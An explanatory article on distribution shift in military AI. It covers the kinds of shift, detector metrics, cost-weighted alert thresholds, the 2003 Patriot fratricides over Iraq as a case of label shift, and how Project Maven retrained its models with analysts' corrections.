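# Distribution shift in military AI when the mission changes

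## How a change of mission changes the data a military AI system sees

Armed forces use machine learning to find vehicles in drone video, classify radar tracks and spot changes between satellite images of the same place. A machine-learning system learns from examples and works best on data that resemble them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it processes in use. It also affects civilian systems, for instance when one hospital adopts a diagnostic model developed at another. Military systems are especially exposed because an army may spend a decade fighting insurgents, lend its aircraft to flood relief, and then reorganise for war with a major power. A system's operational context is the mission, place, season, sensors, opponent and rules under which a force uses it. Most changes of mission alter several of these at once.

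### Learning from examples

Most of the systems at issue learn from labelled pairs. Each pair has an input x, such as an aerial photograph, and a label y, such as "truck", which usually comes from a human annotator. The model is a mathematical function f with adjustable numbers, its parameters. At the outset its answers are close to random. A training program compares each answer with the label, computes a penalty for the error (the loss, L) and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write the average loss over the n training examples as the empirical risk:

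R_emp(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(x_i), y_i)

A low empirical risk proves little by itself, because a model can reach it by memorising its training examples, which is called overfitting. Developers therefore hold some data back. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), a guide from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for evaluators in the US Department of Defense, describes the usual routine. The developer sets aside 10 to 20 percent of the training data as a validation set and uses it to choose among candidate models. An independent evaluator then scores the chosen model on a test set that the developer has never seen.

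Statistical theory explains why such a score deserves trust, and under what condition. Vasankari (2026), in *War Machine Learning*, a Finnish dissertation on military AI, gives the classic bound:

E_out ≤ E_in + √[(8/N) ln(4 m(2N)/δ)]

Here E_in is the error on N training examples, E_out is the error on future examples, m measures how flexible the family of candidate functions is, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The term under the root shrinks as N grows, provided the family is not too flexible. But the proof assumes that future examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Call the training distribution P and the distribution in use Q, and write R_P and R_Q for the expected loss under each. Then

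R_Q(f) = R_emp(f) + [R_P(f) − R_emp(f)] + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)]

More data from P will usually shrink the gap between R_P and R_emp, but it may not shrink the gap between R_Q and R_P, which is the effect of distribution shift. A test set drawn from P cannot measure that effect. For example, a score of 95 percent on summer images of one valley is evidence only about summer images of that valley. Large models with very broad training data reduce the problem but do not remove it. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, broad pretraining often helps a model transfer to new settings, but the setting in which people use it still differs from the training mixture.

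### Kinds of shift

The probability of meeting input x together with label y splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

The term p(x) describes which inputs occur and how often, and p(y) describes how common each class of object is. The term p(y | x) gives the correct class for an input, or the probability of each class when the input is ambiguous. The term p(x | y) describes the range of appearances a class can have. The kinds of shift differ in which of these terms change.

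In *covariate shift*, the inputs look different but the right answer for any given input stays the same: p_train(x) ≠ p_use(x), but p_train(y | x) = p_use(y | x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. A former Pentagon official who supported Project Maven, the US programme for analysing drone video, described a military equivalent to the think tank CSIS: a model trained on images of sunny desert performed worse over snow. (The source for this remark is *AI Under Fire*, a paper by Latent AI, which sells software for this problem.) The correct label for a tank is the same on snow as on sand, but training reinforces any pattern that lowers the loss, so if most of the training tanks stood on sand, the model learns to treat sand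 as evidence for a tank. A new sensor can have a larger effect than new weather. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) counts the change from optical images to synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radio echoes, as covariate shift. For *Multiple Distribution Shift* (2025), Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, including co-authors from the US Department of Defense and West Point, built six sets of aerial images under different simulated weather, trained a detector on each set, and tested the detectors on mixtures of weather.

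*Label shift* is a change in how common the classes are while each class looks the same as before, so p_train(y) ≠ p_use(y) but p_train(x | y) = p_use(x | y). Armoured vehicles may be rare in a counter-insurgency campaign and common at the front of a major war. Each vehicle looks the same in both, but a blurred shape that is probably a lorry in the first is probably a tank in the second, because by Bayes' rule p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) p(y).

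*Concept shift* means that the right answer for the same input changes, so p_train(y | x) ≠ p_use(y | x) even if p(x) stays the same. Suppose a militia moves out of a school and displaced families move in. The building looks the same from the air, but a model that learned to mark it as a military site is now wrong. Hodge and colleagues describe a civilian counterpart, in which a cleaning robot and a medicine-delivery robot in the same hospital face different distributions because their functions differ. Concept shift makes the old labels themselves out of date, whereas label shift changes p(y | x) only through the class frequencies, so an engineer who knows the new frequencies can correct for them.

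A *new class* is a kind of object or event that appears in use but was absent from the training data. For such a class c, p_train(y = c) = 0 and p_use(y = c) > 0. An ordinary classifier must distribute its confidence among a fixed list of labels, so it will label an unfamiliar rocket launcher a "lorry" or "crane", possibly with high confidence. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, says that models in the field are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data. It gives the example of a model mislabelling an object of unknown type when a targeting decision depends on the label.

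Hodge and colleagues treat a new class as label shift, while Tamang and colleagues group it with concept shift as "semantic shift". Distinguishing the three changes is useful in practice because new frequencies require a statistical correction, new meanings require fresh labels, and a new class requires examples that nobody may have collected yet. Engineers also make a coarser distinction between in-distribution data, which come from the same conditions as the training set, and out-of-distribution data, which do not.

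### Shift that an opponent causes

Snow falls regardless of whether a detector is in use, but an enemy who knows or guesses that one is in use has good reason to change the data it receives. If the enemy does so, the distribution in use depends on the model f, so one can write it as Q_f instead of Q. Retraining the model changes f, which gives the enemy a reason to change Q_f again.

UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) describes Russian forces in Ukraine painting military trucks in bold stripes in July 2026. Todd Humphreys of the lab explains that "zebra-striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data". This is covariate shift, because the trucks look different but are still trucks. Both sides in Ukraine also set out inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities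 for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A good decoy looks almost the same as the real thing, but its correct classification is different, so it produces concept shift, or a new class if the model has no label for decoys.

Manipulating sensor data is older than neural networks. Vasankari describes an electronic-warfare method in which an attacker slowly raises the background noise with jamming aircraft. The surveillance radars raise their detection thresholds in response, so the attacking force can get closer before they detect it. An opponent can also influence the training data long before any fighting, by varying its camouflage and routines or by publishing misleading doctrine.

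Brown and colleagues recommend reporting how a model performs under both random and worst-case disturbances of its input, even where deliberate manipulation seems unlikely. Random disturbances estimate the model's average performance under noise and blur. For the worst case, an optimisation program finds the disturbances that most degrade that particular model's performance. The average is less informative against a capable enemy, because the enemy is also looking for the worst case.

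### How evaluators score a detector

Precision is the share of a detector's alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. Suppose a detector recognises 90 percent of armoured vehicles and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of image tiles without one. Over a front line where 1,000 of 10,000 tiles contain an armoured vehicle, it finds 900 of them and raises 90 false alarms on the other 9,000, so recall is 90 percent and precision is 900/990, or 91 percent. In a counter-insurgency campaign where only 10 of 10,000 tiles contain such a vehicle, the same detector finds 9 and raises about 100 false alarms. Recall is still 90 percent, but precision drops to 9/109, or about 8 percent. To an analyst, the detector would seem to have stopped working, even though the vehicles, the camera and the model are unchanged. This is pure label shift, because only the share of tiles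 containing armoured vehicles has changed.

Most detectors attach a confidence to each alert, and the user sets the threshold above which alerts appear. Lowering that threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class as the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over all classes. It runs from 0 to 1, though authors often give it in points out of 100. Because mAP is an average, it can hide a failure on the one class that matters to a mission. It also obscures the cause of a failure. Many detectors first propose regions of the image that might hold an object and then classify each region. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that if the proposal stage misses an object under new conditions, improving the classifier cannot recover it, so they want evaluators to also score the stages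 separately.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the alerts it gives 80 percent confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. In the armoured vehicle example, confidence values that were well calibrated at the front would be far too high in the counter-insurgency campaign.

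A score under one set of conditions also doesn't measure how fast a model deteriorates as conditions change. Brown and colleagues suggest plotting error against the distance between training and test data. They prefer a model that does slightly worse on the original test but degrades slowly to one that starts better and collapses. This is sound advice for a force that does not know its next theatre, but someone has to decide how to measure the distance between, for example, data from Helmand and data from the Donbas.

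### Three missions compared

The table sets out typical conditions. Individual operations depart from them: some insurgents jam drones, and some relief missions take place under fire.

| | Counter-insurgency | Major-power war | Humanitarian mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and viewing angles | Long-endurance drones with video and infrared cameras, circling over one area | Satellites, radar, acoustic sensors and small drones; views range from orbit to treetop height | Satellite images before and after the event; small drones and helicopters at low altitude |
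| Objects sought | People, cars, motorcycles, roadside bombs, patterns of movement | Armour, artillery, missile launchers, ships, aircraft, drones | Survivors, damaged buildings, blocked roads, floodwater, mines |
| How common they are | Rare among dense civilian traffic | Common near the front; launchers rare over wide areas | Damage common near the centre of a disaster; survivors rare in any one image |
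| Enemy deception | Fighters blend in with civilians | Decoys, camouflage, false signals, attacks on data | Usually none |
| Communications | Mostly reliable links | Heavy jamming; loss of satellite navigation | Damaged or overloaded networks |
| Supply of labelled data | Large archives after years in one theatre | Little before the war; plentiful during it, but soon out of date | Archives from earlier disasters; almost nothing from the new one at first |
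| Cost of a false alarm | Harm to civilians, loss of local support | Wasted munitions, fire on friendly forces or civilians | Lost hours for a search team |
| Cost of a miss | An ambush or a bomb goes undetected | A launcher survives and fires | A survivor dies |

A move from counter-insurgency to major-power war brings every kind of shift at once. Radar and satellite images replace much of the familiar video (covariate shift), armour goes from rare to common (label shift), and launchers, warships and foreign drones missing from the old training set appear (new classes). Concept shift occurs when a row of lorries that used to indicate a market now indicates a supply column. The enemy can also study the detector. CSIS gives a hardware parallel in the X2, a drone from the US company Skydio. Its design was built on an assumption about the opponent, much as a training set is. The drone followed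 American procurement requirements from the early 2010s, with Iraq and Afghanistan in mind, and used fixed radio frequencies. When Ukrainian units flew it in 2022, Russian jamming cut its links and shortened its range.

When the mission instead changes from major war to counter-insurgency, label shift and concept shift cause most of the problems. Military vehicles become rare, so a larger share of alarms are false, and the people and cars the system needs to find look like all the others. False alarms can be deadly, as when US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003.

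When a force turns from combat to relief, the biggest change is in what the sensor data means. A collapsed building that a targeting cell would count as a successful strike is now a place for a rescue team to dig. Tents, rafts and people on rooftops may be new classes, while smoke and standing water produce covariate shift. Drones suit this work because crews can launch them quickly and cover large areas. But *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that their small onboard computers limit both the model and any additional program that monitors for shift. When the force returns to combat, weapons become classes again, and a detector trained on disaster victims, who want rescuers to see them, has to detect enemy soldiers who are hiding.

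The last two rows of the table describe something other than distribution shift, since the cost of an error is no property of the data. It still changes what a good system should do. Suppose that p is the model's calibrated confidence that an object is present, that a false alarm costs F and that a miss costs M. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and staying silent one of pM, so the system should alert when

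p > F / (F + M)

If missing a survivor is 99 times as bad as sending a team to an empty house, the threshold is 0.01. If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, it is 0.9. A force that lends its surveillance drones to a rescue operation and leaves the threshold at 0.9 will discard nearly everything the rescuers need. (The formula suits a cue to a human analyst. The law of war sets separate conditions for a decision to fire.)

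There is disagreement over how serious the technical problem still is. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, calls computer vision mature and attributes its limited use to slow adoption. It lists two proven functions: tracking objects over time and detecting changes from a known baseline across wide areas. That judgement is easier to accept where a force has watched the same coast or border for years. In a new theatre, someone has to build the baseline first, and a system using a baseline built in summer will detect change everywhere after the first snowfall.

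### Operating limits and ways to adapt

An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work and has passed its tests: light, weather, terrain, sensor, and types of object. Hodge and colleagues stress that safety claims hold only inside this domain. They give the example of a system that reads European traffic signs, for which a Chinese sign is outside the domain. The model may also fail to recognize a rare European sign, which is inside the domain, because the training data included too few examples. A model can therefore fail even under approved conditions. Users also take systems outside their domain on purpose, as when somebody imports a car designed for American roads into Britain, and a change of military mission often does the same.

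Engineers prepare models for new conditions through fine-tuning, domain adaptation or domain generalisation, which differ mainly in the data they require. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data from the new conditions, normally with labels. Domain adaptation is the broader practice of adjusting a model to a new setting with data from that setting, labelled or not, though Tamang and colleagues reserve the term for the unlabelled case. Domain generalisation means training a model to perform well in new settings without using any data from them. For a force under orders to deploy, the choice often depends on what data is available at the time. Before departure, domain generalisation may be the only option. The first flights provide unlabelled images that can be used for domain adaptation, and labels for fine-tuning come later, after analysts have worked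 through the images.

### Why armed forces find the problem hard

Armed forces often learn where they are going at short notice, so they may have little chance to study the area before deploying an AI system. In *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on British defence, Pearson, Jolley and Evans (2018) note that operations frequently take place in new settings, and they list learning from very little data among the open research questions. They also ask whether planners should build a versatile system for many kinds of conflict or a narrow one for a particular operation and adversary. The narrow system is easier to train and test, but it is less suited to a change of mission.

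Some of the missing data cannot exist yet. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) distinguishes sound data, which are valid examples, from complete data, which cover everything the system may encounter. Completeness is much harder to achieve because rare events yield few examples, and a war that has not happened yields none except in simulation. *Cluttered and complex*, from SPIE, the professional society for optics, adds that fast-changing battles limit access to real training data just when peer adversaries are spreading confusion.

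Other data exist, but developers cannot get them. Vasankari explains that much military data is secret, that many systems have no internet connection, and that armed forces sometimes scatter their records on purpose so that a spy who obtains one part does not get the whole. Much of the rest is lost after a single use. A crew watches a video feed and acts on it, but nobody stores the footage together with the crew's conclusions, which a developer would need as labels.

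Retraining in the field is also difficult. Commercial tools for updating models are generally built for a constant, fast connection to a data centre, which the National Academies committee expected to be unavailable in most Air Force operating environments, especially in a crisis. Forward units would need their own computers and trained staff, and they would have to check that an updated model still works under the old conditions as well as the new. Legal duties to re-test can add to that work. Brown and colleagues reported in 2021 that the defence community had in many cases ignored standard evaluation practice and so credited models with more ability than they had.

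To address distribution shift, developers can collect more varied data, label examples from the new theatre, or generate synthetic images. They can also fine-tune the model, apply domain adaptation or domain generalisation, correct for new class frequencies, or recalibrate the model's confidence. Some build small specialised models instead of one general model, or combine several sensors. Others add a detector that flags out-of-distribution inputs for a person to handle. Commanders can restrict a system to its operational design domain, order new tests before a new mission, or decide not to deploy it.

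## The Patriot missile system in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot is a US Army air and missile defence system that entered service in the 1980s. Its radar tracks objects, and its software classifies each track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars). Engineers wrote the classification rules by hand, so the system had no training set. But its automatic operation suited a very different mix of objects from the one over Iraq, which makes it a useful example of label shift, a change in how common the classes are.

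### An automatic mode from the Cold War

The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no aircraft fly. The Patriot covers lower and more crowded airspace, and the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode when it fielded the system in 1984. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct every step of an interception. After the war, the Army was confident in the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

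In 2003 the Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air-defence role, though batteries could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Over 30 days, batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none caused damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, or about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The Board concluded that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for these conditions.

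The ratio counts only the missiles that Patriots engaged. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* mentions six more that the batteries let pass because of where they were going to land. Including them makes the ratio about 2,700 to one, which barely affects the argument.

### The two shootings

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display marked the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which found that the Tornado's flight profile met the software's criteria for such a missile as the aircraft began its descent. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles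 worldwide, and the inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically (identification friend or foe, or IFF), received no reply, and fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. The inquiry estimated that they had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's path changed.

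Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch, so they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone made the launchers ready again. On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from near Karbala. One battery reported an incoming missile, and the battalion's command centre agreed. Seconds later a second battery also detected a missile and concluded that it was the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes US Central Command's finding that these matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". According to Hawley, an officer at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired.

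Accounts of the error differ. Central Command said that the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile and that the command centre ordered the launch. In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false missile track, and the interceptor's seeker, finding no missile, homed in on the F/A-18. The matter may be impossible to settle, because *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation that relied partly on unnamed sources, reported that none of the battalion's data recorders was working. It also reported that the crew could have called up the track's speed, which would have distinguished an aircraft from a missile, but that the interceptors were launched before anyone checked. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's display also showed the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. That crew had more time, and its officers examined the flight data and held their fire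 despite an order to launch.

### How the mix of objects changes the meaning of an alert

As with the detector of armoured vehicles, precision falls as real targets become rarer. Let r be the share of missiles that the software recognises, f the share of aircraft that it mistakes for missiles, and n the number of aircraft per missile. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alert is right is

P(missile | alert) = r / (r + n f)

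Suppose the software recognises 99 percent of missiles and mistakes one aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. These rates are illustrative, not the Patriot's own. The table shows what happens for every 1,000 missiles.

| Aircraft per missile | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 990 | 100 | 90.8% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 1,000 | 49.7% |
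| 4,000 | 990 | 4,000 | 19.8% |

With 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, the software's designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one aircraft in 1,000 to one in 4 million to make 99.9 percent of alerts correct.

The actual record follows the same pattern, with much lower error rates. US units made 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, which Hawley reports as a fratricide rate of 18 percent. This count excludes the many alerts that crews dismissed as false tracks. Two wrongful engagements in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which would look excellent in a test report. If there had been one friendly aircraft per missile, the same rate would mean about one fratricide in 20,000 engagements.

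Bayes' rule also applies to the agreement between the two batteries that tracked the F/A-18. At 4,000 to one, a second alert from an independent source would raise the probability of a missile from 20 percent to 99.6 percent. But if both radars misread the same aircraft for the same reason, the probability stays near 20 percent.

### Correcting a classifier for new base rates

If a classifier gives probabilities and only the class frequencies have changed, engineers can correct its output without retraining it. They multiply each old probability by the ratio of the new base rate to the old one, then rescale so that the results add up to one. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, use this form:

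p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) [p_new(y) / p_old(y)] / Σ_k p_old(k | x) [p_new(k) / p_old(k)]

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of missiles and aircraft gives a track a 99.9 percent probability of being a missile. If there are 4,000 aircraft per missile in deployment, each class's share in deployment divided by its share in training is about 1/2,000 for missiles and 2 for aircraft, so the corrected probability is 20 percent. A track that scored 99.999 percent drops only to 96 percent. With two classes, the correction never changes the ranking of tracks, so it works like a higher threshold for firing and adds no information about any particular track.

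The formula depends on several assumptions. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, require that each class looks the same as it did in training and that every class in use also occurred in training. A new class has a training base rate of zero, so the ratio is undefined. A false track with no object behind it would be such a class for a model that had seen only aircraft and missiles. The first requirement fails if, for example, IFF equipment breaks down more often in the new theatre than in the training data, because friendly aircraft then look different to the classifier. Zhang and colleagues also require well-calibrated probabilities. A model that wrongly gives an aircraft a 99.999 percent probability of being a missile will still classify it as a missile after the correction.

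Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLSbench* that, in practice, a change in class frequencies usually comes with some change in appearance. During the COVID-19 epidemic, for instance, the share of positive cases changed along with treatments, patients' ages and the virus itself. An approximate correction can still help. Garg and colleagues tested adaptation methods on 560 pairs of datasets, and added class balancing during training and reweighting of the final classifier with estimated new frequencies. These additions often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points under large shifts in class frequency and made little difference when the frequencies stayed the same.

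Someone also has to supply the new base rates. Lipton and colleagues estimate them from unlabelled data. If each class looks the same as before, r and f carry over to the new setting. The share of tracks that raise an alert is then a = rπ + f(1 − π), where π is the unknown share of missiles, and so

π = (a − f) / (r − f)

This works poorly when missiles are very rare. At the illustrative rates, 41,000 aircraft would cause about 41 false alerts, give or take six by chance, while nine missiles would add about nine. If the true false-alarm rate were 1.2 per 1,000 instead of 1, the estimated number of missiles would nearly double. A coalition that schedules its own flights can get a better estimate from its flight plans and intelligence about the enemy's missiles. Even then, the ratio of 4,000 aircraft to one missile is a monthly average. Missiles are far more common in the minutes after an enemy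 launch, and a correction fixed at the monthly average could cause a battery to ignore a real attack.

### Other causes of the shootings

A fair objection is that this incident is weak evidence about distribution shift, because the Patriot was a rule-based system with broken equipment around it. The RAF inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and that a reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The crew had also not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode, which all coalition aircraft used. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an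 MIT thesis, points out that this left the battery with a single source of identification, which failed. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

The objection is largely right about what triggered each shooting. With a working transponder, the Tornado would have landed safely regardless of the ratio of aircraft to missiles. Radar interference isn't label shift either. But the calculation applies to any classifier, learned or hand-written, because it depends only on the error rates and the mix of objects. The mix also determines how often a rare fault can cause harm. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war, so even very improbable failures could lead to fratricide. In a heavy missile raid with few friendly aircraft in the air, the same transponder fault could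 have caused a death on far fewer occasions. Two shootings are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

### Operators' trust in the software

The crews' training gave them little reason to doubt an alert. Hawley describes an organisational culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Operational tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but operator training relied on rote drills and did not include this information. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The result was what psychologists call automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on a machine's recommendations. Hawley attributes it mainly to earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders, and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

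In a heavy missile attack, this trust would have been reasonable. At one aircraft per missile in the example above, 999 in 1,000 alerts are right, and hesitating can get people killed. Over Iraq, the same trust meant firing on much less reliable alerts. Riggs saw crews in Kuwait struggle with false missile tracks before the invasion. According to an internal Army report, a battery in Jordan had encountered the problem earlier, but the information did not reach units in Kuwait. The day after the F/A-18 was lost, the battery that had fired on it reportedly saw 15 ballistic missiles on its display at once. Its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. They were apparently right, but a crew that has learned to ignore alerts may also ignore a real missile.

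### Remedies

The Defense Science Board proposed repairing the encrypted IFF mode, which had also performed badly in many exercises, and creating safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. It also recommended better links between air-defence systems and more operator control over a battery's major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. An unclassified extract quoted by Hawley calls for training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". Reliable IFF and shared tracks would lower the false-alarm rate. More operator control helps only if operators have time and some evidence besides the software's classification, as the crew that spared the second F/A-18 did.

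The Air Force had already imposed a stricter remedy during the war. After the second shooting, it barred the batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask, and says it effectively took the Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against an attack.

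Later changes were only partly successful. When the Army tested upgraded software in 2006, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still frequent. By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had added oversight of firing decisions and was teaching crews to question the software's classifications, but it had not lengthened training much. Similar errors still occurred when tests departed from the script. Hawley nevertheless supports heavy automation against a mass missile attack, because the attack could overwhelm crews who insisted on checking every track. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to bring missiles and hostile aircraft at the same time, so a battery set up for the skies over Iraq would need different settings again.

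## Project Maven from Somalia to Iran

Project Maven is a US military AI programme that began in April 2017 with drone video from counter-insurgency campaigns. Al-Monitor (2026) describes the original version as a narrow experiment to help analysts who had more footage than they could watch. By 2026 Maven had become a targeting platform used at every US combatant command, and it played a large part in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February of that year. Unlike the Patriot's software, Maven's detectors learn from labelled images, so developers can retrain them when the mission changes.

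Most official performance data are secret. Much of what is public comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published the book *Project Maven* in 2026. Kraus (2026) notes in a review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, that it draws on hundreds of interviews, but raises the possibility that officials sometimes gave Manson a curated view.

### The first deployment

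The Pentagon wanted AI in the field by the end of 2017. Maven's team met the deadline in Somalia, where US special forces at Baledogle air base were fighting al-Shabaab insurgents. In an interview for Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson explains that someone on the team knew a commander there and that a failure in Somalia would upset few people. The terrain should have resembled the models' training data, since *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

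The models still worked badly. They assessed each frame of video separately, so the mark around an object flickered. If a model detected a person in 70 percent of frames, at 30 frames a second, and each frame were independent, the mark would appear or vanish about 13 times a second. Real flicker is slower because neighbouring frames are alike, but a detector that scores well on single images can still produce very distracting marks on video. The software also marked far too many objects and fitted poorly with the older systems on the base. The analysts soon stopped using it.

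The team then sent someone who understood drone video to work beside the analysts. This person persuaded them to try again and helped adjust the display. One question was whether to outline a person or cover them with a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on their shoulder. Opinions began to change during a live operation, when an algorithm found someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Even so, Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. That error rate can be acceptable when a miss could cost lives and a person checks every alert, but acting on unchecked alerts would be dangerous.

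### Retraining with analysts' corrections

Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, Maven's deputy chief, described the team's method of retraining at a conference in Washington in May 2018. The trade outlet C4ISRNET reported the steps:

1. An analyst notices an error, such as a palm tree marked as a person, and presses a button labelled "train AI".
2. The software captures a number of video frames from before and after that moment.
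3. The team takes the frames out of the theatre, and annotators correct the labels.
4. The developer retrains the model with the corrected frames and optimises it.
5. The team sends the new version back to the field.

Floyd said the team had expected retraining to take a long time, but it took about a day or less. Staff in Africa Command, where Maven fielded its first algorithm, retrained it six times in five days. This is good evidence that they could retrain the algorithm quickly, but it doesn't show how much each round helped, because Floyd gave no scores from before and after.

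The fourth step is fine-tuning, which starts from the existing model's parameters, θ₀, instead of random ones. The training program then repeats a small correction:

θ ← θ − η ∇L_new(θ)

Here L_new is the average loss on the new frames, ∇L_new is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and η is the size of each step. With small steps and few repetitions, the parameters stay close to θ₀ and the model keeps most of what it learned before. It already responds to edges, shadows and vehicle shapes, so it may need only a modest number of examples to learn that a particular kind of tree is not a person. Training on the new frames alone can still make the model worse at older tasks, so developers often mix in some of the original examples.

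A button of this kind collects more false alarms than missed objects, because a false alarm is visible on the screen, while analysts can report a missed object only if they find it themselves. The corrections will therefore tend to improve precision more than recall. Consecutive frames also add less information than the same number of unrelated frames, since ten seconds of video may contain 300 pictures of one palm tree from almost the same angle. The captured frames also contain a much higher share of difficult cases than ordinary footage, which can distort the model's calibration. Adding a random sample of ordinary frames, labelled with the same care, would reduce all three problems.

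Accounts of the labelling differ. Floyd said some of the programme's best labellers were airmen who did the work while waiting for security clearances. Manson told The Wire China that labelling by service members failed because the work was poor and inconsistent, and that some scrawled expletives on the images in frustration. The team then tried a series of companies, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Bad labels are especially harmful in fine-tuning because the datasets are small. Twenty wrong labels affect a tenth of a 200-image dataset, whereas they would hardly matter in one with 100,000 images.

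Operators could also adjust a model without retraining it, by moving a slider that set the confidence threshold. Floyd said some might want to see only detections with at least 80 percent confidence, while others might go down to 20 percent to catch things people usually miss. By the formula given earlier, a threshold of 80 percent suits a task where a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, and 20 percent suits one where a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. This holds only if the model's confidence is calibrated, which it may not be when the model has just come from another region.

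### Separate models for separate regions

Floyd wanted operators to choose from a set of models tailored to different regions, as he did not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. A regional model can use local patterns that would cause errors elsewhere, and developers can retrain it without risking the performance of models for other regions.

The main drawback of training a separate model for each region is that each model has less data. In the statistical bound given earlier, the gap between training error and future error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples. If developers divide the same images equally among four regions, that part of the bound about doubles for each model. Separate models are worthwhile only if the better match to local conditions outweighs this loss. It probably will for a desert and a snowfield, but it may not for two deserts with similar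 vehicles.

The number of models also grows quickly. Covering six regions, two seasons and three types of sensor would take 36 models, each with its own labels, tests and updates. Someone has to pick the right model for each mission, and a crisis may start in a region that has no model. Each model also depends on a company to retrain it. After Google left Maven in 2019, another company maintained its algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work, according to Kraus.

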